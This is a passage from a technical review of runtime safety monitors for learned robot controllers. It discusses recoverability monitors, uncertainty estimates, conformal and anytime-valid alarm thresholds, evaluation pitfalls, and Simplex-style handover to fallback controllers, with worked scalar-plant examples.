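Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained such a monitor for the Unitree G1 humanoid robot. Cutting the power would make the robot fall, so an emergency stop has to bring it to a stable standing position. The monitor predicts whether a stop would succeed from the current state, and it has no uncertainty term. In simulation, it correctly identified 88.8% of states from which stopping would fail. Changes to joint damping or motor response barely affected this figure, but raising the ground friction reduced it to 74.7%. The feet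 gripped so firmly that a sudden stop tipped the robot over the edges of its feet, a kind of failure missing from the training data. A learned estimate of recoverability therefore depends on the plant used in training, just as a certificate does.

In October 2026, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, added an uncertainty term to a monitor for the same type of robot. They first defined a score g that is negative when the robot is upright and still, and positive otherwise. The monitor's value function predicts the lowest g that a balancing policy will reach within three seconds:

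V(x) = average of min g(xₜ) over the next 150 steps.

A low V means the balancing policy will probably steady the robot. The average covers randomly varied friction, body mass, motor response and sensor noise.

A network trained only on ordinary falls and recoveries tends to overestimate the chance of recovery from unfamiliar states. Feng and colleagues therefore trained an "explorer" to push the simulated robot into states with high uncertainty, while avoiding states clearly beyond recovery. They ran the balancing policy from these states, added the results to the data and repeated the process for 30 rounds. In one test, the share of recoverable states that the monitor identified after the most violent pushes rose from 42.5% to 87.1%.

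The uncertainty estimate σ resembles random network distillation. A second network, which includes a fixed random component, learns to reproduce V, and σ is the difference between its output and V. The monitor switches from walking to balancing when V exceeds −0.2 or σ exceeds 0.2, and balancing continues until the robot stands still.

The team tested the monitor on a normal walking policy and on one impaired by heavy sensor noise and blackouts. The robot received pushes of random length up to a maximum, with 4,096 trials per setting.

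| Walking policy | Longest push | Falls without monitor | Falls with monitor | Trials with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Normal | 0.15 s | 2.98% | 2.59% | 9.2% |
| Normal | 0.30 s | 12.21% | 8.94% | 20.2% |
| Impaired | None | 35.01% | 10.55% | 93.3% |
| Impaired | 0.15 s | 41.21% | 13.28% | 94.4% |
| Impaired | 0.30 s | 47.75% | 20.75% | 94.8% |

For the normal policy, the monitor prevented about a quarter of the falls at the longest pushes and caused no interruptions when nothing was wrong. It predicted every fall, so the remaining falls happened because the balancing policy failed to rescue the robot. The larger improvement for the impaired policy is weaker evidence for the monitor, because the monitor switched to the balancing policy in over 93% of trials, and a timer that always switched might have done nearly as well.

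Feng and colleagues compared ways of training V and of exploring new states, but every monitor they tested on the humanoid used the uncertainty trigger, so these results do not show how much σ contributed. They describe the learned monitor as uncalibrated, and their test on the physical robot was a demonstration for which they reported no failure rates.

The closest ablation is in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), which studies a different system. The team trained a world model from camera images and used it to predict whether a robot could still avoid failure. The model sometimes predicted impossible escapes. In one example, it predicted that a simulated car about to enter an unfamiliar danger zone would jump to a safe place. The team therefore treated any predicted step with high ensemble disagreement as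 a failure when training the safety filter.

In one test, a simulated arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Each method had 1,000 trials.

| Method | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Filter without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Filter with uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

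The uncertainty term cut failures by a third, but the filter replaced about five times as many actions and left more trials unfinished. Uncertainty has a narrower role here than in Premise 3. A separate value function estimates whether the plant can recover, and uncertainty marks the states where that estimate is unreliable. The value function must therefore detect oscillations that grow while uncertainty is low.

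Uncertainty can signal instability only if the input contains evidence that the estimate is unreliable. Feng and colleagues point out that a slipping foot and a firm step can have nearly identical states at the moment of contact but completely different outcomes. Their V and σ depend only on the current state, so at that moment they would be nearly the same in both cases.

### Policies that are stable by design

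Engineers can also restrict the policy so that training cannot produce an unstable loop. *React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a conventional controller that already stabilises the plant. An observer, a model running alongside the plant, predicts each measurement. The learned network receives only the difference between prediction and measurement, a form of one-step residual, and adds a correction to the conventional controller's action. The network must be stable, meaning that any two copies given the same inputs converge to the same behaviour at a guaranteed rate.

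In the scalar plant, the earlier policy u = −0.9x + cr, where r is the latest residual, has this form. If the observer's model is exact, r contains only outside disturbances and does not depend on the policy's actions. The correction cr then cannot form a new feedback loop, so the plant is stable for every c. Training can therefore choose c to maximize any reward, even one that ignores stability.

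Barbara and colleagues compared this design with ordinary networks that also corrected a stabilising controller but received the raw measurements. In one simulated task, some of the ordinary networks looked stable over the 100 seconds used in training and performed better than the original controller, but diverged in longer tests, where the stable-by-design policies kept working. In another, an ordinary network balanced a pole well at most masses but became unstable when the pole was light, although training had included light poles. Neither failure involved a new plant, so a novelty detector would have had nothing new to detect until the motion itself became unusual.

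The guarantee assumes that the original controller stabilises the plant and that the observer predicts the plant exactly when there are no disturbances. For nonlinear plants with incomplete measurements, unknown disturbances weaken the guarantee, so the response stays bounded but two runs from different starting states may not converge.

At b = 0.2, the observer's model of the scalar plant is wrong. The residual becomes r = −0.8u₋, where u₋ is the previous action, so the correction feeds back on itself. The deviation grows by 2% a step under the original controller and by about 7% with c = 0.5, but with c = −0.5 it eventually shrinks by about 13% a step. Both corrected policies were provably stable on the healthy plant, and training there gave no reason to prefer c = −0.5, the one that remains stable under the fault.

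To allow for an imperfect model, Barbara and colleagues also limit how strongly the network's output can change in response to its input. They calculated the limit for a pole whose mass could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.35 kilograms, using an original controller that was stable across that range. The resulting policies also stabilised the pole across the range. An engineer therefore has to know beforehand which property of the plant may change and by how much. The proof would not cover a heavier pole or a failing motor.

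## Setting the alarm threshold, and calibration when conditions shift

Every monitor needs a threshold above which its signal triggers an alarm. Premise 4 is that engineers can choose this threshold and know the error rates beforehand. They can largely predict the false alarm rate, as long as operating conditions resemble the data used to set the threshold. The rate of missed failures is harder to predict, because engineers can estimate it only from recorded failures.

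### Intervals, probabilities and alarm rates

Calibration means agreement between stated and observed error rates, but papers use the word for different rates. Prediction intervals are calibrated if they contain the outcome at the stated rate. For the healthy scalar plant, a model might predict with 95% confidence that the next state lies between 0.10 and 0.20, and such predictions might be right 95% of the time. An operator can't tell from the model's accuracy whether the loop is stable.

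A calibrated failure probability is closer to what an operator wants, because a reading of 10% should mean that a failure follows 10% of the time. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) presents monitors that estimate the probability of breaking a safety rule within the next h steps. Each monitor uses a model in which the system moves at random between states that the sensors only partly reveal. Limited data leave the transition probabilities uncertain, so the model stores a range for each one, and the monitor reports the highest risk that the ranges allow. If the chance of moving to an unsafe state lies between 0.2 and 0.3, it reports 0.3. The reported risk is never lower than the best estimate from the same sensor readings as long as the true probabilities lie within the ranges, but a fault can move them outside.

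A calibrated false-alarm rate is a weaker property. It means the alarm sounds in a known share of normal episodes. Engineers can achieve it with normal data alone, even if the score can't be interpreted as a probability.

Some methods use a calibration step without producing any of these. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) trains reinforcement learning policies on recorded data and divides the disagreement among value networks by a quantile of their prediction errors. Removing this division from training cut the score on one task from 59.3 to 16.1 in a test with one random seed. But Upadhyay describes the quantile as a scale factor, not a guarantee for individual states. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever the scaled disagreement exceeded 1 would have no known error rate.

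### Rates per step and per episode

Even a low false-alarm rate per step can overwhelm an operator. The chemistry arm runs at 50 steps a second, so a rate of 0.1% per step gives three false alarms a minute. At the tokamak's 10,000 steps a second, the same rate gives ten every second.

The false-alarm rate per step doesn't determine how many episodes will contain an alarm. A normal episode of 1,000 steps covers 20 seconds of the arm's work. At a rate of 0.1% per step, 63% of these episodes would contain at least one false alarm if alarms occurred independently at each step. The figure would be 0.1% if the alarms filled a few episodes completely, and 100% if every episode had exactly one. Scores at neighbouring steps tend to be similar, so false alarms are unlikely to be independent, and engineers have to count the episodes that contain one.

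*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) shows this problem in OpenVLA, a large vision-language-action model that learned by imitation to turn camera images and written instructions into robot actions. Mahato and Ren set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the step scores from runs with unaltered images. In those runs, their best monitor was in a warning state for only 2.63% of steps but started 3.32 separate warnings per episode. Some of the warnings may have been justified, since OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 episodes with unaltered images.

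A common way to keep isolated spikes in the score from triggering alarms is to wait before raising one. The monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) raises an alarm only after the score has stayed above the threshold for a fixed number of consecutive frames. This delays every true alarm by the same number of frames. It also changes the false-alarm rate, so the engineer has to calibrate the threshold with the waiting rule in place.

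### Conformal calibration on whole episodes

Conformal calibration treats each episode as a single data point. The engineer runs the finished controller through 99 normal episodes, records the largest score in each, and sets the threshold at the 95th smallest of these 99 values. In operation, the alarm sounds whenever the score exceeds this threshold.

The largest score of a new normal episode is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the largest scores of the other 99 episodes. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm anywhere in the episode is at most 5%. For n episodes and a target false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest of the episodes' largest scores, where the brackets mean rounding up. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*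 (2026) applies this rule to robot policies and notes that the actual rate falls short of α by less than 1/(n + 1).

Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of at most 5% requires at least 19 normal episodes, and guaranteeing 0.1% requires at least 999. This guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. With 99 episodes and a 5% target, about one set in 40 would produce a threshold whose actual false-alarm rate is above 10%.

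The counting argument assumes exchangeability, meaning every ordering of the 100 episodes is equally probable. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) describes it informally as a distribution that stays the same across deployment environments and over time. Episodes are exchangeable if the controller and plant stay the same and the starting states come from the same source. Steps within an episode aren't exchangeable, because each state depends on the one before.

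The argument holds for any score, and even a random number would satisfy the 5% limit. In the scalar plant, suppose the 99 episodes start at random points between 0 and 1, and the score is the disagreement among the three policies, 0.082|x|. The threshold is then about 0.078. If the actuator weakens while the plant is at x = 0.5, the score reaches this threshold after 33 steps, only about two steps before the plant leaves its recoverable set. The alarm is nearly useless here, even though its false-alarm rate is exactly as promised.

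Many scores rise during every normal episode, as several did on the lunar lander, so a constant threshold must be high enough for the final steps. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses a threshold that varies with time. The method calculates the average score at each step from 30% of the normal episodes, then uses the rest to find the most that a normal episode's score exceeds that average at any step. The limit on false alarms again covers the whole episode. According to the paper, exchangeability holds only approximately when the robot performs a task missing from the calibration data.

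### Missed failures need recorded failures

None of this limits the number of missed failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* points out that a guarantee on detection would require calibrating on both successful and failed runs. *Failure Prediction and Classification* uses both. For each candidate threshold, it counts the normal episodes with an alarm and the failed episodes without a timely one, and checks whether each count is low enough to rule out an unacceptable rate. If no threshold passes both tests, the method returns none. To be 95% confident that a single threshold misses at most 10% of failures, an engineer would need at least 29 recorded failures, all caught in time.

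*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a related method, which calibrates on recordings where the moments to detect are marked. The monitor then finds every such moment in a new recording with a chosen probability. Both methods' guarantees cover only failures like those on record. An industrial plant may have very few recorded failures, and a new kind of fault is not exchangeable with them.

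Calibration can also take place before operation begins. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) calibrates the decision to approve a reinforcement learning policy for continuous industrial processes. A "false go" is the approval of a policy that fails too often. In one comparison, choosing test runs close to the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions gave 4.4% false goes after 152 runs, compared with 8.6% after 400 runs spread more widely. But approval does not help detect faults that arise later, during operation.

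### How a response to alarms changes the data

A change in conditions breaks exchangeability. If the change is harmless, such as a new payload that the controller handles well, false alarms can become far more frequent than the guaranteed rate. The loss of exchangeability matters little if the change is dangerous, because the operator then wants the alarm to sound.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, measured the size of this effect on simulated robots trained by imitation. Their signal was the disagreement among a policy's proposed actions for several wordings of the same instruction. They set a threshold that 10% of normal decisions should exceed. On a different set of tasks, where disagreement was typically twice as high, 39% of decisions exceeded it.

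Acting on the signal had a similar effect. In one set of tasks, 15.6% of decisions exceeded the threshold when the controller ignored the signal. This rose to 33.3% when the controller responded to high disagreement by making new decisions more often, because it then made a larger share of its decisions in the states the threshold was meant to flag.

*Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls a shift caused by the controller's own changes "endogenous". *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) gives the example of a robot that adjusts its safety margin around pedestrians. The pedestrians then walk differently, so the data used to set the new margin no longer apply.

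A fallback controller can cause the same problem in an industrial plant. Once it takes over, nobody can observe whether the episode would have ended normally. If the engineer discards all interrupted episodes and recalibrates on the rest, each round removes the top 5% of normal scores and lowers the next threshold. After ten rounds, the alarm would sound in about 40% of the episodes that counted as normal at the start. If the plant can run safely without intervention, the engineer can avoid this by keeping a set of calibration episodes in which the monitor only records its score.

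### Weighted, adaptive and robust methods

Weighted conformal methods count some calibration episodes more than others. Suppose 10% of normal episodes were windy during calibration, the overall false-alarm rate was 5%, and every false alarm occurred in wind. Half of the windy episodes then triggered an alarm. If half of normal episodes are windy in operation, the false-alarm rate rises to 25%. The engineer can correct for this by giving each windy calibration episode a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each calm one a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, then choosing the threshold from the weighted scores.

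This works if the engineer knows the new proportions and wind affects the scores as it did before, so it suits a known input shift. For a dynamics shift, calculating the weights would require the probability of each whole episode under the new dynamics, which is rarely available. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) says that the difficulty of calculating these weights has held back practical use, particularly in high-dimensional spaces. Reweighting also can't help with conditions that never occurred during calibration.

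Adaptive methods need no description of the shift and correct the threshold after each error. A simple version changes the threshold q after every normal episode:

q ← q + η(e − α),

where e is 1 if there was a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and η sets the size of the correction. With α = 5%, a false alarm raises the threshold 19 times as much as a quiet episode lowers it, so the long-run average settles at one false alarm in 20 episodes.

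The method requires knowing which alarms were false, but this can't be observed once a fallback controller intervenes. The guarantee also holds only on average, as *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out about one such method, so it can still be met despite a long burst of errors if quiet periods follow. Slow wear can also go unnoticed, as with a sliding baseline, because the threshold rises with the wear if operators keep classing the episodes as normal.

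Robust methods assume a limit on the shift instead of using feedback. According to *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), a threshold calibrated under one policy is valid only for that policy. The method calculates the most a policy change could alter any episode's score and adds this amount to the threshold. If no score can rise by more than 0.005, raising the threshold by 0.005 preserves the false-alarm limit.

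A higher threshold makes the alarm less sensitive. In the scalar plant, raising the threshold from 0.078 to 0.083 would delay the alarm until x is just above 1, when recovery is no longer possible. The engineer must also justify the limit on the shift, which is hardest for the unforeseen faults that make a monitor worth having.

### Checking at every step without a calibration set

Another approach, called an anytime-valid test, needs no calibration set and allows a check at every step, however long the episode lasts. The monitor keeps a score like a gambler's account, which starts at 1 and can never fall below zero. At each step, it bets that something is wrong. If nothing is wrong, no bet makes a profit on average, and by Ville's inequality the account has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. More generally, the monitor keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most α by raising an alarm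 only when the account reaches 1/α.

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, used such a test in October 2026. Their barrier function B is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and must not rise on average from one step to the next. (Yu and colleagues used the opposite convention, with low values for danger.) If these conditions hold, the chance of ever becoming unsafe is at most the value of B at the start. The monitor tests the third condition by updating its account M after every step:

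M ← M · (1 + λ[B(x') − B(x)]).

The stake λ depends only on earlier observations and never exceeds 1/B(x), so the account M can't become negative. If λ always equals 1/B(x), M is the current value of B divided by its starting value. If B starts at 0.02, the alarm sounds when B reaches 0.4. If B starts at 0.1, the alarm sounds only when B reaches 2, although states with a value of 1 may already be unsafe. The team's adaptive version stops betting while B is falling. If B first falls from 0.1 to 0.01, M doesn't change during the fall, and the alarm can sound when B then rises to about 0.2.

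Cao and colleagues first tested a small simulated system with a valid certificate, running 1,000 trajectories from each of 1,000 starting states. At the 5% level, the highest false-alarm rate from any starting state was 4.8% for the simple bet and 0.9% for the adaptive one. On two systems with invalid certificates, the adaptive bet raised alarms more than 5% of the time from about 80% of the starting states, while the simple bet did so from 18% and 24%. On one of these systems, a stricter setting still raised alarms in 47% of trajectories, although no trajectory became unsafe. Cao and colleagues state that the monitor detects evidence against the certificate and does not predict unsafe states.

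They also tested a simulated robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action policy trained mainly by imitation. To create faults, they rotated its commands, added a dead zone to the actuator, or pushed the hand with a constant force. An alarm locked the arm's joints. Without this stop, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. The table compares three thresholds, which differ in how much evidence they require early in the run.

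| Threshold early in the run | Limit on false alarms | Faulty runs with an alarm | Exits despite the stop | Median warning, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 27% | 137 | 19 | 52 |
| Constant | 10% | 131 | 40 | 64 |
| Higher | 10% | 63 | 65 | 50.5 |

The best result, 19 exits, came with the weakest guarantee. None of the 30 fault-free runs triggered an alarm, but so few runs can't rule out a true false-alarm rate of nearly 10%. The median warning, counting only exits that came after an alarm, was 52 steps, or 2.6 seconds at the arm's 20 steps a second. No alarm came earlier with the constant threshold, but the median is longer because the fastest exits no longer had an alarm and weren't counted. In some of those exits, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence for an alarm had accumulated.

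The limit on false alarms applies only if the certificate is valid on the healthy machine. The team trained each of the arm's barrier functions on 20 normal runs and acknowledges that functions trained this way are not guaranteed to be valid. The functions also received 134 exact coordinates from the simulator, including object positions, which a real robot would have to estimate.

*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) reports that when an assumption of this kind failed on real streams of forecasts, anytime-valid detectors raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold tested. The automatic response to those alarms then caused the damage. The paper recommends reporting the number of alarms on clean data alongside any such guarantee. The guarantee also restarts with each episode, so a 5% limit permits false alarms in about five of every 100 normal episodes.

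### Faults in evaluation

Published detection scores can be misleading even when the threshold is sound, for example if researchers test a monitor on the same situations they used to train it. When Mahato and Ren covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle, its success rate fell from 57% to 17%. They trained a simple classifier on the policy's internal activity to recognise the last steps before a failure. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.972, while the variance of the policy's actions under small image changes scored 0.496, no better than chance.

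However, the training and test runs used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the classifier may partly have recognised familiar runs. It scored 0.689 when the researchers shifted the camera image instead of covering it, but those runs also used the same tasks and starting positions. Mahato and Ren therefore claim only that the classifier can separate these steps in hindsight, not that it predicts failure in new episodes.

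Episode length is a less obvious reason a monitor can seem more accurate than it is. Many robot tests stop as soon as the robot succeeds, while failed attempts continue to a time limit. An alarm that sounds after a fixed time will then catch most failures and stay silent in most successes. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *EgoOddball* by replacing a monitor's score with a clock that used no sensor data. They compared the clock with FIPER, a failure detector by Römer and colleagues that combines novelty with action entropy.

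Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes without an alarm, so random guessing scores 0.5. The time-weighted score gives less credit for catching a failure the later the alarm comes. The last column includes only runs still in progress at a quarter of the time limit and counts only alarms raised by then, so the clock scores 0.5 by definition.

| Task | Accuracy: clock | Accuracy: FIPER | Time-weighted: clock | Time-weighted: FIPER | FIPER at a quarter of the time |
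|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.726 | 0.661 | 0.511 | 0.542 | 0.547 |
| Stacking | 0.500 | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.617 | 0.601 |
| PushT | 0.971 | 0.712 | 0.525 | 0.554 | 0.533 |
| Pretzel | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.498 | 0.676 | 0.669 |
| PushChair | 1.000 | 0.969 | 0.833 | 0.836 | too few runs |

The clock matched or beat FIPER's accuracy on four of the five tasks, so FIPER's high detection rate is weaker evidence of early warning than it seemed. The time-weighted score largely removed the clock's advantage. In a separate test with 816 new episodes, changing only the rule for ending an episode raised the clock's accuracy from 0.500 to 0.965. Choosing a monitor's settings on the test data also inflates results. When Li, Fan and colleagues chose FIPER's settings on one half of the runs and tested on the other, its time-weighted score fell by 0.040 on average.

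AUROC has the same weakness if it uses the highest score of each episode. A detector that reacts only at the moment of failure can score 1 and give no warning. Li, Tan and colleagues found that the number of decisions in an episode predicted failure with an AUROC of 1.000 in one set of tasks. Four detectors scored between 0.836 and 1.000 on whole episodes but only 0.444 to 0.629 on the first five decisions. That test had 14 failures in 500 episodes, too few to reveal a weak early signal. In a second test, with 51 failures, disagreement between wordings did give a weak early signal, with an AUROC of about 0.6.

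### Action uncertainty compared with other monitors

In *REAP*, an October 2026 comparison that includes warning time, Liu, Qing and colleagues tested their own method, ReAP, against three monitors based on action uncertainty. STAC measures inconsistency among sampled actions, Diff-DAgger uses the error measure from the policy's own training, and ACCEL follows the path by which the policy turns random noise into an action. ReAP learns from successful and failed runs to recognise failure in camera images and to predict the result of a proposed action. The team calibrated thresholds on successful runs held out of training.

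The table gives balanced accuracy and a balanced time-weighted score for three simulated robot policies. It also includes random network distillation, which measures novelty.

| Monitor | π0: accuracy | π0: time-weighted | π0.5: accuracy | π0.5: time-weighted | Fast-WAM: accuracy | Fast-WAM: time-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 0.578 | 0.490 | 0.554 | 0.507 | 0.506 | 0.487 |
| Diff-DAgger | 0.531 | 0.454 | 0.560 | 0.513 | 0.460 | 0.438 |
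| ACCEL | 0.777 | 0.628 | 0.644 | 0.512 | 0.556 | 0.491 |
| Random network distillation | 0.874 | 0.751 | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.585 | 0.537 |
| ReAP | 0.865 | 0.780 | 0.785 | 0.701 | 0.779 | 0.651 |

A monitor that never raises an alarm scores 0.5 on the time-weighted measure, as does one that always raises an alarm at the first step. Five of the nine results for action uncertainty are below that level. A monitor can easily raise alarms early if false alarms don't count against it. Diff-DAgger's alarms on π0 had an average detection time of 16% of the episode, but its accuracy was close to chance.

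On three physical robot tasks, accuracy ranged from 0.546 to 0.721 for STAC, 0.517 to 0.639 for ACCEL, and 0.713 to 0.900 for ReAP. Part of ReAP's advantage comes from training on failures, which the action-uncertainty monitors STAC and ACCEL don't use. Episode length may also have inflated the accuracies if successful runs ended early.

Every policy in this comparison learned from demonstrations, so the spread of its actions reflects variation in the demonstrators' actions. The scores are therefore weak evidence about a SAC controller, whose spread has other causes.

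## Handing over to a fallback controller

Premise 5 is that the alarm sounds while the fallback controller can still recover the plant. An alarm that sounds later is no help, even if its false-alarm rate is known. Whether the premise holds depends on the monitor, the fallback controller, and how quickly the switch happens.

### The Simplex architecture

Engineers paired untrusted controllers with trusted ones long before deep networks controlled machines. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) presented the Simplex architecture as a safe way to upgrade the software of a running plant. The standard protection at the time was to run the same program on several computers and follow the majority. This helps when one computer breaks, but not when the program has a design error, because every copy has the same error.

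Simplex backs up a high-performing controller that is too complex to verify with one that performs less well but is simple enough to verify. Switching logic selects which controller's command reaches the actuators.

The logic only needs to check that the simple controller could still stabilise the plant after a command is carried out. If it might not be able to, the logic rejects the command. Sha (2008) explains in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* that this check does not require determining whether the command is correct. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a complex normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the secondary one can stabilise it.

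The scalar plant shows why this works. Suppose its actuator limit is |u| = 1.2 instead of 1, so the healthy plant is recoverable from any |x| below 6. The fallback u = −2x, capped at the limit, brings it back from all of these states. At x = 5, a command of −0.5 would lead to 5.5, so the logic accepts it. A command of +1.2 would lead to 7.2, so the logic rejects it and the fallback moves the plant to 4.8 instead. Every step therefore ends in a state that the fallback can handle, and the next step starts from that state. This holds for any untrusted controller.

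Sha and colleagues demonstrated this with a computer balancing an inverted pendulum. Audience members could insert bugs into the control software while it ran, and performance never fell below the trusted controller's. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) applies the architecture to robots and vehicles that rely on deep learning.

Using an uncertainty alarm to trigger the handover changes the switching logic. The Simplex safety guarantee then no longer holds, because low disagreement among networks does not show that the next state is recoverable. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) calls for verifying the switching logic as well as the safety controller, but a monitor made of neural networks is about as hard to verify as the policy it monitors.

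However, the original logic depends on a recoverable set that changes with the plant. If the actuator weakens to b = 0.2, the set shrinks from |x| below 6 to |x| below 1.2. Logic that still uses the model of the healthy plant would accept commands long after recovery had become impossible. An alarm might compensate for this weakness.

### How much time an alarm leaves

Suppose the actuator weakens at x = 0.5, and the learned policy u = −0.9x lets the deviation grow by 2% a step. The monitor measures disagreement among the three policies from the earlier ensemble and sounds an alarm when it exceeds its value at |x| = 1, the edge of the training data. The alarm sounds at step 36, when the deviation first exceeds 1. The fallback could still recover the plant at step 44, when x is 1.195, but no controller can at step 45, when x is 1.219.

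The alarm therefore leaves eight steps to confirm it and switch controllers. A rule that waits for eight high readings, as the chemistry arm's monitor does, would use seven of them. The transfer also takes time. Sha and colleagues prove that the three-computer version of Simplex removes a faulty controller from control within two sampling periods of a detectable violation. If the transfer took two steps here, confirming and switching would take nine steps, one more than is available.

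The table compares several monitors for this fault. The last column gives the time the fallback needs to bring x below 0.6, which is half the distance to the edge of the recoverable set.

| Monitor | Fallback starts at step | x at that step | Steps until x is below 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step residual with CUSUM | 2 | 0.52 | Already below |
| Disagreement, immediate switch | 36 | 1.02 | 7 |
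| Disagreement, eight high readings | 43 | 1.17 | 17 |
| Disagreement, eight high readings and a two-step transfer | 45 | 1.22 | Never |
| Simplex logic with the healthy plant's model | 70 | 6.79 | Never |

A late switch is risky even when it succeeds. After a switch at step 44, the fallback would need 27 steps to bring x below 0.6, and a disturbance of 0.005 at the start of those steps would make recovery impossible. The residual alarm avoids this problem by sounding much earlier.

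The eight-step margin also depends heavily on the size of the fault, because a weaker actuator speeds up the drift and shrinks the recoverable set. At b = 0.18, the disagreement alarm sounds at step 19 and recovery becomes impossible at step 21. At b = 0.15, recovery becomes impossible at step 10, but the alarm doesn't sound until step 12. An engineer who tested the monitor only at b = 0.2 would miss this failure and conclude that Premise 5 holds.

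Nobody knows the plant's condition when the alarm sounds, so the fallback also has to work whether the plant is healthy or weakened. Among controllers of the form u = −kx, only those with k between 1 and 2.2 stabilise both the healthy plant and the weakened one, which has b = 0.2. With k = 2, each step multiplies a small deviation by −0.8 on the healthy plant and by 0.8 on the weakened one. The more forceful u = −6x works well on the weakened plant, but after a false alarm it would make the healthy plant oscillate without settling.

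A fallback that tolerates both conditions is slower in normal operation. On the healthy plant, the fallback u = −2x takes 21 steps to reduce a deviation from 0.5 to 0.005, while the learned policy takes four. An operator would therefore want the learned policy in normal operation, and each false alarm slows the correction of deviations by switching to the fallback.

### Rapid switching and smooth transfer

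Many monitors return control to the learned policy as soon as the signal falls below its threshold. In the scalar example, the fallback's first action reduces x from 1.02 to 0.98, which clears the alarm. The learned policy then lets x drift above 1, and the alarm goes off again. Control passes back and forth every few steps while x stays between 0.96 and 1.02. The plant remains recoverable if nothing disturbs it, but it never returns to its target.

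With more than one state variable, rapid switching can make a plant unstable even if each controller alone would stabilise it. Suppose the plant has two state variables, x and y. Under the learned policy they follow

x' = 0.5x + 2y and y' = 0.5y,

and under the fallback they follow

x' = 0.5x and y' = 2x + 0.5y.

Either controller returns the state to zero if it runs without interruption. But if the controllers alternate at every step from x = 0, y = 1, the state goes to (2, 0.5), (1, 4.25), (9, 2.125) and then (4.5, 19.1). The state grows because each controller amplifies the deviation the other has just created, and is switched out before the deviation it created itself has died away.

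The usual remedy is a minimum dwell time, the number of steps each controller must keep control before a switch. In this example, five steps are enough. But a dwell time for the learned policy could delay an urgent switch to the fallback. Applying a dwell time only to the fallback also works here if it is at least six steps, because the deviation then shrinks over every cycle, however briefly the learned policy acts.

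Chekan, Etesami and Langbort (2026), in *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching*, study how to choose dwell times for linear plants. In their setting, an outside authority announces the next mode and the algorithm decides when to switch to it. The expected squared size of the state at each switch must be at most a set fraction of its value at the previous switch, plus an allowance for noise. They point out that calculating a dwell time typically requires full knowledge of the dynamics, so their algorithm estimates the dwell time from data. After a fault, an operator also lacks full knowledge of the dynamics and has little time to collect data, so a long fixed dwell time for the fallback is safer.

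Dwell time alone is not enough to decide when the learned policy should return. In the scalar plant, disagreement falls because x has returned to a familiar range, even though the actuator is still weak. The one-step residual is more informative at first because the fallback's stronger commands make the fault easier to detect. With u = −1.2, the residual is 0.96, compared with 0.36 when the fault began. But near the target it shrinks to zero again, although the fault remains. Before returning control to the learned policy, an operator would have to repair the fault or test the actuator with deliberate small commands.

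The handover can also disturb the plant, especially if the new controller keeps internal state, such as a running estimate of the load. Sha and colleagues therefore replace software in stages. The new software first receives live measurements and computes commands that are not sent to the plant. It takes control only after its output has settled. This suits a planned upgrade, but after an alarm there may be no time to wait, so the fallback should run in the background from the start.

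A controller without memory can still make the command jump. At step 36, the scalar plant's command changes from −0.92 to −1.2. Blending the two commands over ten steps would soften the jump, but x would rise for another five steps, to 1.08, before falling.

### A chemistry robot with a rule-based backup

In August 2026, Jones and colleagues published tests of their robot arm for chemistry, which learned by imitation and hands control to a rule-based backup when the variance across an ensemble of networks is high. They trained up to 15 recurrent networks for the ensemble, each on a random quarter of 4,000 demonstrations that software had generated from ten human demonstrations.

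The team tried thresholds at the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles of the variance in successful runs. An action component counted as uncertain when eight of the last nine or ten readings exceeded its threshold. At 50 steps a second, detecting uncertainty this way takes at least about 0.16 seconds.

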